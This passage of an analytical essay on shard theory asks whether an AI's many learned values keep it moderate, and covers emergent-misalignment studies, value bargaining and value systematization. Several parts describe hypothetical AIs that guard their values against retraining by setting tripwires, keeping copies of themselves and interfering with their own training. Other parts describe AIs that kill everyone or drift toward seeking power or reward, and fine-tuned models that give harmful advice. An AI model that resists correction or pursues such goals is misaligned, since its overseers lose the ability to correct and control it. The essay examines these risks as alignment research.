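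The games-shard would disappear only if something eroded computations that the agent does not use. Chan suggests regularization, a group of training techniques that keep a network simple, often by shrinking its parameters. If the games-shard's score shrank by 1% per episode, its share in its own contexts would fall from 92% to 71% after another 100 episodes and to about 50% after 500. Whether real training erodes unused values this way is an open question that matters a great deal for premise 4.

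### Control by a bloc

A group of shards that favour the same thing can make an agent behave as if it had one value, even if no single shard controls it. The six shards that favoured something sweet had this effect in the earlier example of ten.

When the critic of Turner's story raised the problem of systematic mistakes, a defender of the theory answered that training would produce many diamond-shards with slightly different concepts of a diamond. The visible result would be a harmless preference, perhaps for cut and polished stones over rough slabs. The critic replied that a mix of shards does not guarantee a mix of behaviour, because highly correlated shards are effectively in control if together they have enough of the total weight. The critic also thought that whatever causes errors in one imperfect shard will probably cause errors in many of the others.

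Having many shards gives little protection if they all formed in response to the same rewards and share the same flaws. Suppose each of ten shards has a 10% chance of badly overrating a certain plan, and the agent carries out the plan if at least six overrate it. If their errors are independent, the agent carries out the plan about once in 7,000 times. If they always make the same errors, it does so once in ten times, which is no better than having a single shard.

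### Rivalry inside the diamond-making AI

In Turner's story, the diamond-shard could still lose its dominance after it controls most of what the AI does. Seeking power continues to help the AI earn rewards, so training keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard relative to the others. By this time the AI understands roughly how training changes it, so it can foresee that a different balance of shards would lead to fewer diamonds. The diamond-shard therefore bids against plans that would allow that change.

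Turner describes the AI as having an alignment problem of its own. More training could make it care less about diamonds. A change of context could also alter which shards are active, so that the diamond-shard controls the AI during training and the power-seeking shard takes over after deployment. Or some shards might suddenly bid for the AI to modify itself in their favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup".

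The AI in the story considers several defences. It could set tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift too far. It could limit how strongly each shard can activate, or override some of the changes training makes to its parameters. The rivalry ends when the shards agree on a utility function.

Turner acknowledges that he made up the details, so the story is not evidence that real agents will behave this way. But it does show that these defences require an AI to be able to monitor its own shards, keep copies of itself and interfere with its training. Its developers would have good reason to deny it these abilities, because an AI that can protect its values from a power-seeking shard can also stop people from correcting them.

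The defences also preserve whatever balance exists when the AI puts them in place. If the diamond-shard is already dominant, they will help it stay dominant.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Nobody seems to have observed one agentic shard taking control of a network from the others. The closest evidence comes from traits that are trained in one context and then appear in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

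It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after training was about 50%, but weaker models hardly showed the effect. Training on the same code had no similar effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

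Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other kinds of bad data also produce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well without the broad effects. They found no strong example of this, though the broad effects varied from question to question.

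The cause remains contested, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, but one explanation resembles control by a bloc. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad data from four unrelated domains affected the same small set of directions in a model's activations, and that these directions existed before the extra training. Blocking them during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model, without extra training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains also increased broad misalignment. Seemingly separate bad habits, learned in different domains, may therefore all strengthen one underlying disposition.

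This falls well short of one shard taking control. Even GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only about half the time. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas a shard that took control strategically would have a goal. They also trained the models to imitate examples, so the results provide little evidence about whether a shard can prevent its rivals from getting rewards.

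The effect may not last, either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was quite brittle and sensitive to apparently minor features of the data, including answer length. With length held constant, further training could make models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. A shard that had secured its control should be harder for further training to dislodge.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case that is closer to shard theory because it involves reinforcement learning. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and the rewards for this happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The rewards applied only under the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of the creatures increased there, they also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because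 later training reused text the models had written. Mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality.

Context still mattered, though. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. A habit can evidently spread to every context and remain much stronger in the one where it began. But goblin metaphors are only a verbal habit, so the case isn't evidence of whether a shard with a goal would displace others.

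### What might protect the other shards

One reply to the objection is that varied training will preserve many shards, because different tasks reinforce different ones. This assumes that no single disposition helps with every task. If one does, adding more tasks will strengthen it further and may remove the values that help with only a few.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the reply. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers mentioned the sea or fishing. A user bored on a road trip got safe suggestions, while one bored on a fishing trip got a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

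Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger gap. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 22.3% of the time when prompted to format its answer like code. For GPT-4.1 the figures were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. This is much like the toy model with separate scores, in which neither influence takes over and each is strong in its own contexts.

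This supports the claim that training can preserve several influences, but not the hope that the result will be moderate. Here the harmful influence survived, and the usual tests missed it. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples greatly weakened it, reducing misaligned answers to code-like prompts to 0.41%, though this was still several times the rate for ordinary prompts. Mixing in other data may also be the most practical defence. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four ways to prevent misalignment from spreading during training, and mixing in carefully chosen general examples worked best overall. But developers who use this method would need to test for the harmful trait in contexts like those where the model learned it.

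Another reply is that the other shards could foresee a takeover and bid against it, as they do in Udell's student who turns down the law school. This works only if the threatened shards are active when the agent decides, respond to predictions about the agent's future values, and have enough combined weight to prevail. A reflex-like shard would fail at least the second condition, and the Oreo-shard fails the first. The shards that met the conditions would mostly be agentic, so this resistance might leave a balance among a few powerful shards but would not protect dozens of small ones. The student's other shards also treat the egotistical shard roughly as a dominant shard would treat its rivals, according to the objection.

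Perhaps the most natural reply is that people keep many values throughout their lives, even though they can reflect and plan. Some people let an addiction or a cause take over, but most don't. This reply applies to AI only if whatever protects people's values also protects an AI's. On AXRP, Pope described an experiment that makes this doubtful. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer to look for salt, although their only experience of the sprayer had been unpleasant.

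Pope's explanation is that inborn brain circuits can make an animal that needs salt seek whatever it has learned to associate with salt. This interest did not come from past rewards and would survive a lack of recent ones. Hunger and tiredness may similarly revive some human values, however long a person has neglected them. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an AI no equivalent of these needs.

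Developers might be able to add a program that regularly revives values the AI has neglected. Pope pointed out that they can label training text by the kind of behaviour it contains, and that a simple program could then use the labels to call up each kind when needed. However, someone would have to decide in advance which values to include, and a dominant shard might bid for plans that disable the program.

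## Whether shards could agree on a single utility function

An agent's shards might also stop restraining one another by agreeing on a single utility function for the agent to maximize from then on. Hopes for moderation often rest on the idea that shards bargain, but if they bargain well enough, they may reach this kind of agreement. Premise 4 would then be false even though no shard had defeated the others, because the agent would no longer have separate shards to bid against an extreme plan.

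Shard theorists call such an agreement a values handshake, and the case for expecting one is easiest to follow through examples.

### What the shards gain from an agreement

In the last part of Turner's story about the diamond-making AI, the diamond-shard has several parts. One favours acquiring diamonds, and another favours looking at a diamond but is active only when one is nearby. Suppose the AI is beside a diamond when it gets a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. It stays to look and misses the chance. If it had acquired the distant diamonds first, it could still have looked at the nearby one afterwards. That would have been a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one party and harms none.

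Turner also describes an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog-shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and less time for dogs than if it had concentrated. Both shards would gain from a policy of not daydreaming at work.

In these examples, a single change of behaviour is enough to avoid the waste. More often one shard has to give something up, but an agreement can still help if it covers several occasions. Suppose the agent could leave the dog park an hour early and earn five more diamonds. It could also leave work two hours early to see the dogs, but would earn two fewer diamonds. It does neither, because the dog-shard is strongly active at the park and the diamond-shard is strongly active at work. If it left both places early, it would have three more diamonds and one more hour with the dogs.

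The agent misses this gain because in the park it treats an hour with dogs as worth more than five diamonds, while at work it treats the same hour as worth less than one. If it used any fixed rate between one and five diamonds per hour, it would leave both places early. An agent that found and made every such trade would end up using the same rate everywhere, and would therefore be maximizing a weighted sum of diamonds and hours with dogs.

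In Turner's story, the AI removes such conflicts by modifying itself so that its shards become one stable utility function, active in every context. Only the shards active at the time take part. The AI has killed everyone by then, and its weak approval-shard is active mainly near people, so that shard might well have no influence. The result also depends on how strong each shard is at that point. The parts of the diamond-shard that pursued diamonds most aggressively had received the most reward, so they have the most influence.

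### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that seems to say what a values handshake must look like. It concerns a society and its members, but the members could equally be shards. The options are lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem makes three assumptions:

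1. Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the conditions for describing someone as an expected-utility maximizer.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility for any lottery *p* is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

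By the third assumption, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. The members and the group all maximize expected utility, so each values a fifty-fifty gamble between two lotteries at the average of the utilities it assigns to them. The function that turns the members' utilities into the group's must therefore preserve averages: if each member's utility for the gamble is the average of its utilities for the two lotteries, the group's must be too. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant meets this condition for every possible gamble. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors supplied correct ones.

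The third assumption does not require the weights to be positive. Suzuki's *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem* gives a version that does, by requiring the group to prefer a lottery whenever some member prefers it and no member objects. Shards would presumably need this condition to agree, since a shard with a negative weight would be better off without the agreement.

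*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights are the same in every state of the world and under every policy. A shard, by definition, influences decisions more in some contexts than in others, so an agent that fits the theorem is no longer made of shards. It still cares about dogs and diamonds, and it may divide its efforts between them if each brings diminishing returns. But it has no reason to spare things that none of its shards valued.

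The paper also points out that the theorem assumes all members use the same probabilities, and fails if they have their own subjective ones. This is probably not much of an obstacle for shards if, as Turner guesses, they share one model of the world. Differences in patience are a bigger problem. Suppose two shards start with equal weights, but one discounts outcomes by 10% for each day of delay and the other by 50%. The patient shard then has about 95% of the total weight for outcomes five days away, and 99.7% for outcomes ten days away. To keep to the shards' agreement, the agent has to remember when they made it and let the impatient shard's influence fade on schedule. This favours the farsighted shards, which already had the advantage in keeping the agent away from contexts that activate their rivals.

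The theorem supports the handshake less than it may appear to, because its second assumption is that the group already has a utility function, and it does not show that a collection of shards would acquire one. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post about a single agent with several values, comes closer to supporting the objection. It concludes that the agent should maximize the expected value of a linear combination of those values. The standard mathematics behind such results shows that if an agent can randomize between policies, and no alternative to its policy would benefit one shard without harming another, then its policy maximizes some weighted sum of the shards' utilities.

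It doesn't follow that the shards should adopt the weighted sum as their goal. The earlier agent divides one unit of resources between shards A and B, and each shard's utility is proportional to its share. With equal weights, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the same sum as any other split of the whole unit. If the agent maximized that sum and the weights shifted to 0.51 and 0.49, it would give everything to A. It would be much safer for shards like these to agree on the division itself. The agent would then keep both values, although it would still use up the whole unit.

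### Shards that cannot rank every option

Harsanyi's first assumption requires each shard to rank all possible gambles. Training could produce a shard that comes close to this. In Turner's story, the developers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, which averages 2.5 diamonds. They reward it for taking the gamble and penalize it for taking the certain two. Turner expects this to make the AI more like a diamond maximizer, at least in similar situations. But most training includes no such choices, and many shards may be little more than reflexes.

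Such shards probably violate the axiom of completeness, under which an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why an agent might do neither. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

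A reflex that responds to the sight of a doughnut fails this test. It has no response to a ten-year plan, even one that includes a hundred doughnuts, so it has no utility to enter in Harsanyi's formula. The more farsighted shards could make up a number for it, but then they would be deciding how much the reflex counts.

Economists have extended the theorem to such cases. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon allow both the members and the group to have gaps in their preferences, and find that the group's preferences correspond to a set of weighted sums. The agent with the dogs, for example, might use every rate from one to five diamonds per hour. It would accept six diamonds for giving up an hour, refuse half a diamond, and have no settled preference about three. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or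 completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a more general result in which the link between the members' preferences and the group's is still linear.

Gaps of this kind differ from the shifting priorities that shard theory describes. The agent with a range of rates uses the same range in the park and at work, while an agent made of shards may have one definite rate in the park and another at work. So even if an advanced agent kept some preferential gaps forever, its priorities might no longer depend on context.

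### Contracts between subagents

The case for a single utility function would be stronger if gaps in an agent's preferences also closed over time. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences will follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning it could do better by its own standards. They describe such an agent as resembling a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto.

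In the dog park example, suppose the chance to leave the park early and the chance to leave work early each arise on half of all days, and each shard can veto any change that leaves it worse off. The dog-shard then vetoes leaving the park early, and the diamond-shard vetoes leaving work early. If they signed a contract in advance to take both chances whenever they arose, they would gain an average of 1.5 diamonds and half an hour with the dogs per day. The contract commits the agent to an exchange rate between one and five diamonds per hour with the dogs, where previously it had none. Each further contract could narrow the range, until the agent behaved as if it had complete preferences.

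Wentworth does not think this requires real subagents. A single agent with the same gaps should make the same commitments, although he said in a discussion that he had never worked through the mathematics.

Thornley's essay argues against a broader claim, that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited for this claim and found none that proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't refer to dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences.

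The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again. It has now lost a dollar for nothing, but its preferences didn't require either swap. Thornley suggests that an agent can prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down. Having turned down the egg and the dollar, the agent would keep the album.

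Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and that it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. An agent made of reflexes could not follow the policy, because the agent must remember rejected options and apply that memory in a new context. These abilities are still far less than a utility function, so shards able to enforce one such rule could stop some of their waste without merging.

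Sami Petersen developed this reply formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, in support of Thornley's proposal for an AI that would not resist shutdown. Under Petersen's rule, an agent must choose a plan that is acceptable now and that no other such plan previously beat. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

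The rule might still complete the agent's preferences in practice, if each choice reduced the options it could accept later. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. When it discovers unexpected choices, its options can narrow, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. If chance plays no part, at least as many options remain open as there are groups, however many choices the agent faces.

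Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the narrowing still happens, but all at once. Petersen answered that picking an option does not reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick differently if offered the same choice again. Wentworth replied that the preferences an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour are what matter for safety, and asked whether those would still have gaps.

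Researchers also disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble pays the egg on heads and the album on tails, while another pays the album and a dollar on heads and the egg and a dollar on tails. The second gamble offers the same chances of the same prizes, with an extra dollar. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two gambles' prizes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that the agent must still prefer the gamble with the extra dollar. If so, part of Wentworth and Lorell's case survives, because an agent can identify some gains only by considering its chances as a whole.

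Thornley and Petersen seem right that avoiding waste does not force an agent to adopt a single utility function. This removes one reason to think a full merger is inevitable, but it gives little support to the moderation argument. Suppose an agent can spend everything on dogs, spend everything on diamonds, or spend half on each, and has preferential gaps between all three. Every option is then acceptable, including the extremes, and a competent agent will efficiently carry out whichever one it picks. The gaps would restrain such an agent only if some further rule favoured the middle option.

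### The exchange between Dai and Turner

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, either because the shards compromised or because one coalition won. Turner agreed that many such agents would, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". In Turner's view, an agent makes a utility function to help it judge decisions, and the function does not replace what the agent already cared about.

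The agent will therefore reject some utility functions. Suppose one would lead it to fill half the universe with tiny patterns that barely count as dogs and the other half with patterns that barely count as diamonds. If the shards foresee this, they will bid against that function, because the outcome is not what they care about. Turner also expects them to concentrate on situations the agent is likely to meet, and not to waste computation on a policy for very strange ones.

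Dai thought that explicit maximization would be more attractive to the shards than this suggests, because it would guarantee that they never interfered with one another again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easy for the agent to merge with similar agents. Dai accepted that the shards would reject a function with visibly absurd results, but thought that several dangers would remain.

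The shards could choose the wrong utility function, since individual shards need not be very intelligent or rational. Turner's safeguard works only for results that the shards foresee, and they have to judge the function before the agent starts optimizing it. The merged agent could go on to find plans that none of them had imagined, and there may no longer be a separate shard to bid against those plans. The shards could reduce this risk by making the agreement easy to reopen, but they would lose some of the stability that made it attractive.

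Dai also pointed out that the chosen function might suit the AI but not people. The shards' approval would be little reassurance unless they closely matched human values, including the relative strength of those values. This seems to be Dai's most serious point. In Turner's own story, the AI kills everyone and then makes a great many diamonds, and its shards are content with that outcome. Turner accepted this ending because the story was only about getting an AI to value diamonds. But it is also a case in which the moderation argument's safeguard, the need for the shards' approval, works as intended and does not prevent a catastrophe.

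Finally, competition might push AIs to become more like optimizers before their shards were ready, or to build other AIs that were more competitive and riskier. Dai compared this to how hard people find it to stop their own AI arms race. An agent with rivals may not have much time for its shards to negotiate, so there is less reason to hope that they would examine each utility function patiently before accepting one. This does not show that the merged agent would be extreme.

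### The cost of weighing every context

Pope's doubts about the handshake are more practical. Pope said on AXRP that a complete agreement may be possible in principle, but that the agent could weight its shards correctly only if it knew how often it would encounter the contexts that activate each one.

In Baker's example, the doughnut-shard bids 10 when there is a doughnut in the room and 1 when there is only a mirror, and the thinness-shard does the reverse. An agent that expects to spend 60% of its time with doughnuts and 40% with mirrors might weight the shards by their average bids, which are 6.4 for the doughnut-shard and 4.6 for the thinness-shard. If it actually spends 40% of its time with doughnuts and 60% with mirrors, the correct weights are reversed, and the agent has committed itself to favouring the wrong shard.

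A real agent faces far more than two contexts. If 20 features of a situation can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations, and with 50 features there are about 10¹⁵. Pope therefore suspects that the effort required grows exponentially. Pope adds that if anyone did extract a utility function from something as complicated as a brain, it would also be extremely complicated, and nothing like a wish to turn the planet into money.

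The last point is some reason to worry less about an AI that maximizes paperclips, but an extreme plan can still rank highest under a complicated utility function. The argument about the effort of reaching agreement is stronger, though it applies mainly to perfect agreement, and shards could make a partial agreement instead.

An agent can estimate an average without examining every case, as pollsters do. By imagining 10,000 typical situations, it could usually estimate how often a shard would be active to within about one percentage point. The accuracy depends on how many situations it samples, and hardly at all on how many are possible. The agent would still need to know which situations are typical, but it has to predict that anyway to plan. So the exponential computation needed to examine every situation does not seem to prevent an approximate handshake.

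An approximate handshake, with small departures from unanimity, may also produce much the same kind of agent as a full one. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a group utility function violates conditions like Harsanyi's by no more than some fixed amount, it differs from a weighted sum of the members' utilities by at most half that amount.

But Nascimento's result requires the violations to be small everywhere, and sampling cannot ensure this. If a context comes up once in a million situations, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. The shards could reach an excellent agreement about daily life that doesn't cover that context. Moderation matters most in decisions that are likely to be rare, such as whether to take a single opportunity to seize a large amount of computing power. When one arises, the agent would have to fall back on bidding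 or apply its everyday weights to a case they had never been checked for.

Human contracts suggest that shards would not automatically fill such holes over time. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) try to explain why people leave contracts incomplete even when they can foresee and describe what might happen. Settling the terms for one event leaves less to argue about if it occurs, but those terms become a reference point that can make it harder to negotiate when something else happens. Two shards that had agreed on a doughnut every Saturday might find it harder to agree about an unexpected doughnut on Sunday. The explanation depends partly on feelings about fair treatment, which shards might not have, so it may not apply to them.

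Pope's argument makes it unlikely that a capable agent would have one utility function that correctly weighs everything its shards ever cared about. It does much less to rule out an agent that acts on a rough utility function most of the time, which is the possibility that matters for the moderation argument. Such an agent would have lost most of its shards' restraint in ordinary situations, and might gain little from that restraint in unusual ones.

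### How reflection resolves a conflict

All of this assumes that the shards have definite preferences when they begin to negotiate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responding to Turner's diamond story, argued that what an AI's shards become depends heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts as it reflects. His main example is that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care as much about distant people as about those in front of them, or might equally decide that they had been caring too much about those in front of them.

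Harsanyi's theorem takes the members' utilities as given, so it doesn't help here. Suppose a harm-shard bids with a strength of 1 for each victim the agent can see and 0.001 for each one it can't. Its total bid against a plan that would harm 100,000 distant people is then either 100,000 or 100, depending on which number the agent comes to regard as its real value. The same training produced both numbers in the same shard, and which one the agent keeps after reflection may determine whether the shard can stop the plan.

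The stronger feeling does not always win, either. Soares describes someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The unease may be what remains after reflection. Soares also expected many of the diamond-making AI's shards to have little to do with diamonds, because training it to think would reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world. Soares saw no reason for reflection to make the AI value diamonds in particular, and thought it would probably fill the universe with something else.

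Turner agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, but gave a simple reason to expect the AI to keep valuing diamonds. If the diamond-shard is strong when the AI considers a new utility function, the shard will bid against any function that would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner thought this argument was fairly strong, but admitted it needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values.

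Turner also distinguished competition for resources from direct opposition between values. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete for energy and materials, but their goals are otherwise compatible. They can trade, perhaps by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. But hostility to a rival group directly opposes kindness, so there may be no trade that satisfies both. If the other shards are powerful and active during reflection and the hostile shard is not, Turner expects them to work around the hostility and eventually remove it.

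This makes the outcome easier to understand, but it only partly protects values that restrain an agent. A shard against causing harm that activates at the sight of suffering may be as absent from abstract reflection as the hostility is. One commenter on the exchange expected the final utility function to reflect only the one or few shards most closely tied to reflection, such as a shard for doing science or seeking power. The commenter compared the other shards to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around without believing that eating ice cream is morally valuable. An AI might regard its reluctance to cause harm in the same way.

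Another commenter suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Developers could set an AI tasks that require it to think about its own values, and reward it for reaching the conclusions they want. The harm-shard would then have a history of reward in the context where it most needs to be active. No one knows how much a value learned in other tasks, such as finding diamonds in mazes, would carry over to reflection without such training.

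Pope has informally asked language models questions of roughly this kind. In one, he told the model that it could press a button that would make it hate humans, and argued that pressing the button was a good idea because anyone who hates humans would approve. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, readily agreed to press it. A later one, text-davinci-003, refused but could not explain what was wrong with the argument. GPT-4 identified the mistake, which was to confuse the model's present values with the ones it would have after pressing the button. These answers suggest that models had become better at defending their stated values against a bad argument. They provide little evidence about how a model would choose between two values it already had, or whether it would act on its answer.

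## Whether values simplify into one goal as models become more capable

An agent could end up with a single goal even if its shards never agreed on one. It might notice that one simple value seems to account for most of what it cares about, and come to care about that value instead. Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization* (2023), calls this process value systematization and considers it the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire a far-reaching goal that people did not intend. It threatens premise 4 more directly than a values handshake does, because it doesn't require the shards to plan, bargain or keep promises, only that something in training or in the agent's own reflection favours simpler values.

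### Old values as special cases

In Ngo's account, an agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He models this on the history of science. When physicists accepted general relativity, they came to see Newton's laws as a special case of a broader theory rather than discarding them.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, including that lying is wrong and that promises matter. They then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which explains many of those intuitions and gives an answer when they conflict. In milder examples, a child who likes winning games grows into an adult who wants large achievements, and a person's separate objections to pollution and logging become a general environmentalism.

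Unlike a scientific theory, a new value has no data to fit, but it can preserve more or less of what the agent already cared about. Ngo calls this preservation conservatism. Systematization trades simplicity against conservatism. People differ in how they make the trade, and hardly anyone tries to systematize some preferences, such as their taste in food. Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity, because it requires accepting some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

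Ngo expects an advanced AI to begin with values closely tied to whatever earned rewards in training. Some would be welcome, such as honesty and obedience, and others less so, such as stockpiling resources or appearing trustworthy. At this stage Ngo expects the AI to behave acceptably. A sudden grab for power would conflict with many of its values, and the bad ones would prevail mainly in cases that matter little to the good ones. This is nearly the moderation argument, and Ngo accepts it for an AI that has not yet systematized its values. What happens afterwards depends on which values the AI groups together:

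| Earlier values | Simpler value that might replace them |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would ideally have wanted |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

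The first two outcomes would be good and the other three bad. Obedience appears in both groups, so instilling a good value does not ensure a good result.

Developers might also fail to anticipate the change. Ngo compares the AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. If an unfamiliar situation prompts an AI to systematize its values, earlier tests in familiar situations will have measured the values it had before the change.

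Ngo suggests several reasons why a neural network's values might become simpler. Training already favours simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with regularization. Networks sometimes "grok" a task, fitting their training examples early on but learning the general rule only after much more training. If developers rewarded an AI for accurately stating its intentions before it acted, it might come to favour intentions that are quick to state. However, each training step changes a network only slightly, which helps preserve its existing values. Nobody knows which of these effects would be stronger, and Ngo agrees that the whole idea is speculative.

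### The value that does not fit

Systematization could most harm a value that does not fit the broader value replacing the others. Ngo imagines an AI with N values that replaces all but one of them with a single broader value. The remaining value then accounts for a disproportionate share of the complexity of the AI's values, so dropping it would simplify them a great deal.

Suppose an AI has ten values and each takes 10 units of information to specify. Dropping one cuts the total by 10%. If a broader value that takes 20 units replaces nine of them, the total falls from 100 units to 30, and dropping the tenth value would then cut it by a third. The pressure to remove the tenth value has grown, even though that value is no weaker or more complicated than before.

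If an AI's values merged into one goal, a reluctance to cause harm could easily be left out. Curiosity, ambition and helpfulness all become easier to satisfy with more resources, so an AI might see them as forms of a wish to be able to do more. A reluctance to cause harm is harder to see that way because it mostly rules actions out. The moderation argument depends on this value more than on any other.

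Ngo gives two reasons to doubt that simplifying its values would lead an AI to a goal as absurd as filling the universe with paperclips or tiny molecular patterns. First, an AI that cared at all about its original values would find such a goal alien and hesitate to let its values change that much. Second, Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people about such changes, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so have less need to simplify.

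The other reason is that a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has. Even a superintelligence would think about people, cities and institutions as well as molecules. "Maximize power" would be about as simple for it to represent as "maximize this molecular pattern", and much closer to what it cared about before. "Maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complex.

These are good reasons to doubt the paperclip story, but they give little reason to expect moderation. An AI that maximized power would be as extreme as one that maximized paperclips. Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but sceptical of people who cite shards as evidence that the risk from AI is very low, because systematization could leave some shards with almost no influence. For example, someone who deeply values honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects,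 and start lying whenever it is useful.

### Why simplicity should win

Thane Ruthenis, who has written several essays on how agents form values, raised the most direct objection in a comment on Ngo's post. If an agent cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake, it has no reason to rewrite itself to care about W just because W would explain all three. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. W would replace them only if the agent also valued simplicity, and valued it more than X, Y and Z combined. Ruthenis adds that an unlimited preference for simplicity would lead the agent to drop all its values, since having none is simplest.

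Ngo replied that unsystematized values are often not well defined. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, and wrong to push someone in front of it, yet they also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. Together, these views don't settle what to do in a new case. An agent that wants clear preferences in unfamiliar situations has to revise some of its views, and Ngo thinks a highly capable mind will have ways to notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense.

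The reply explains why an agent would change its values but not why it would simplify them. One commenter asked why it shouldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do. Another suggested that it could add an exception for each conflict. Expert chess players learn this way, and their rules become more numerous and less rigid as they improve. A third commenter answered that chess players can use loose rules because they have one overriding aim, to win. An agent made of shards starts without such an aim, so it seems at least as likely to keep adding exceptions as to settle on one overriding value.

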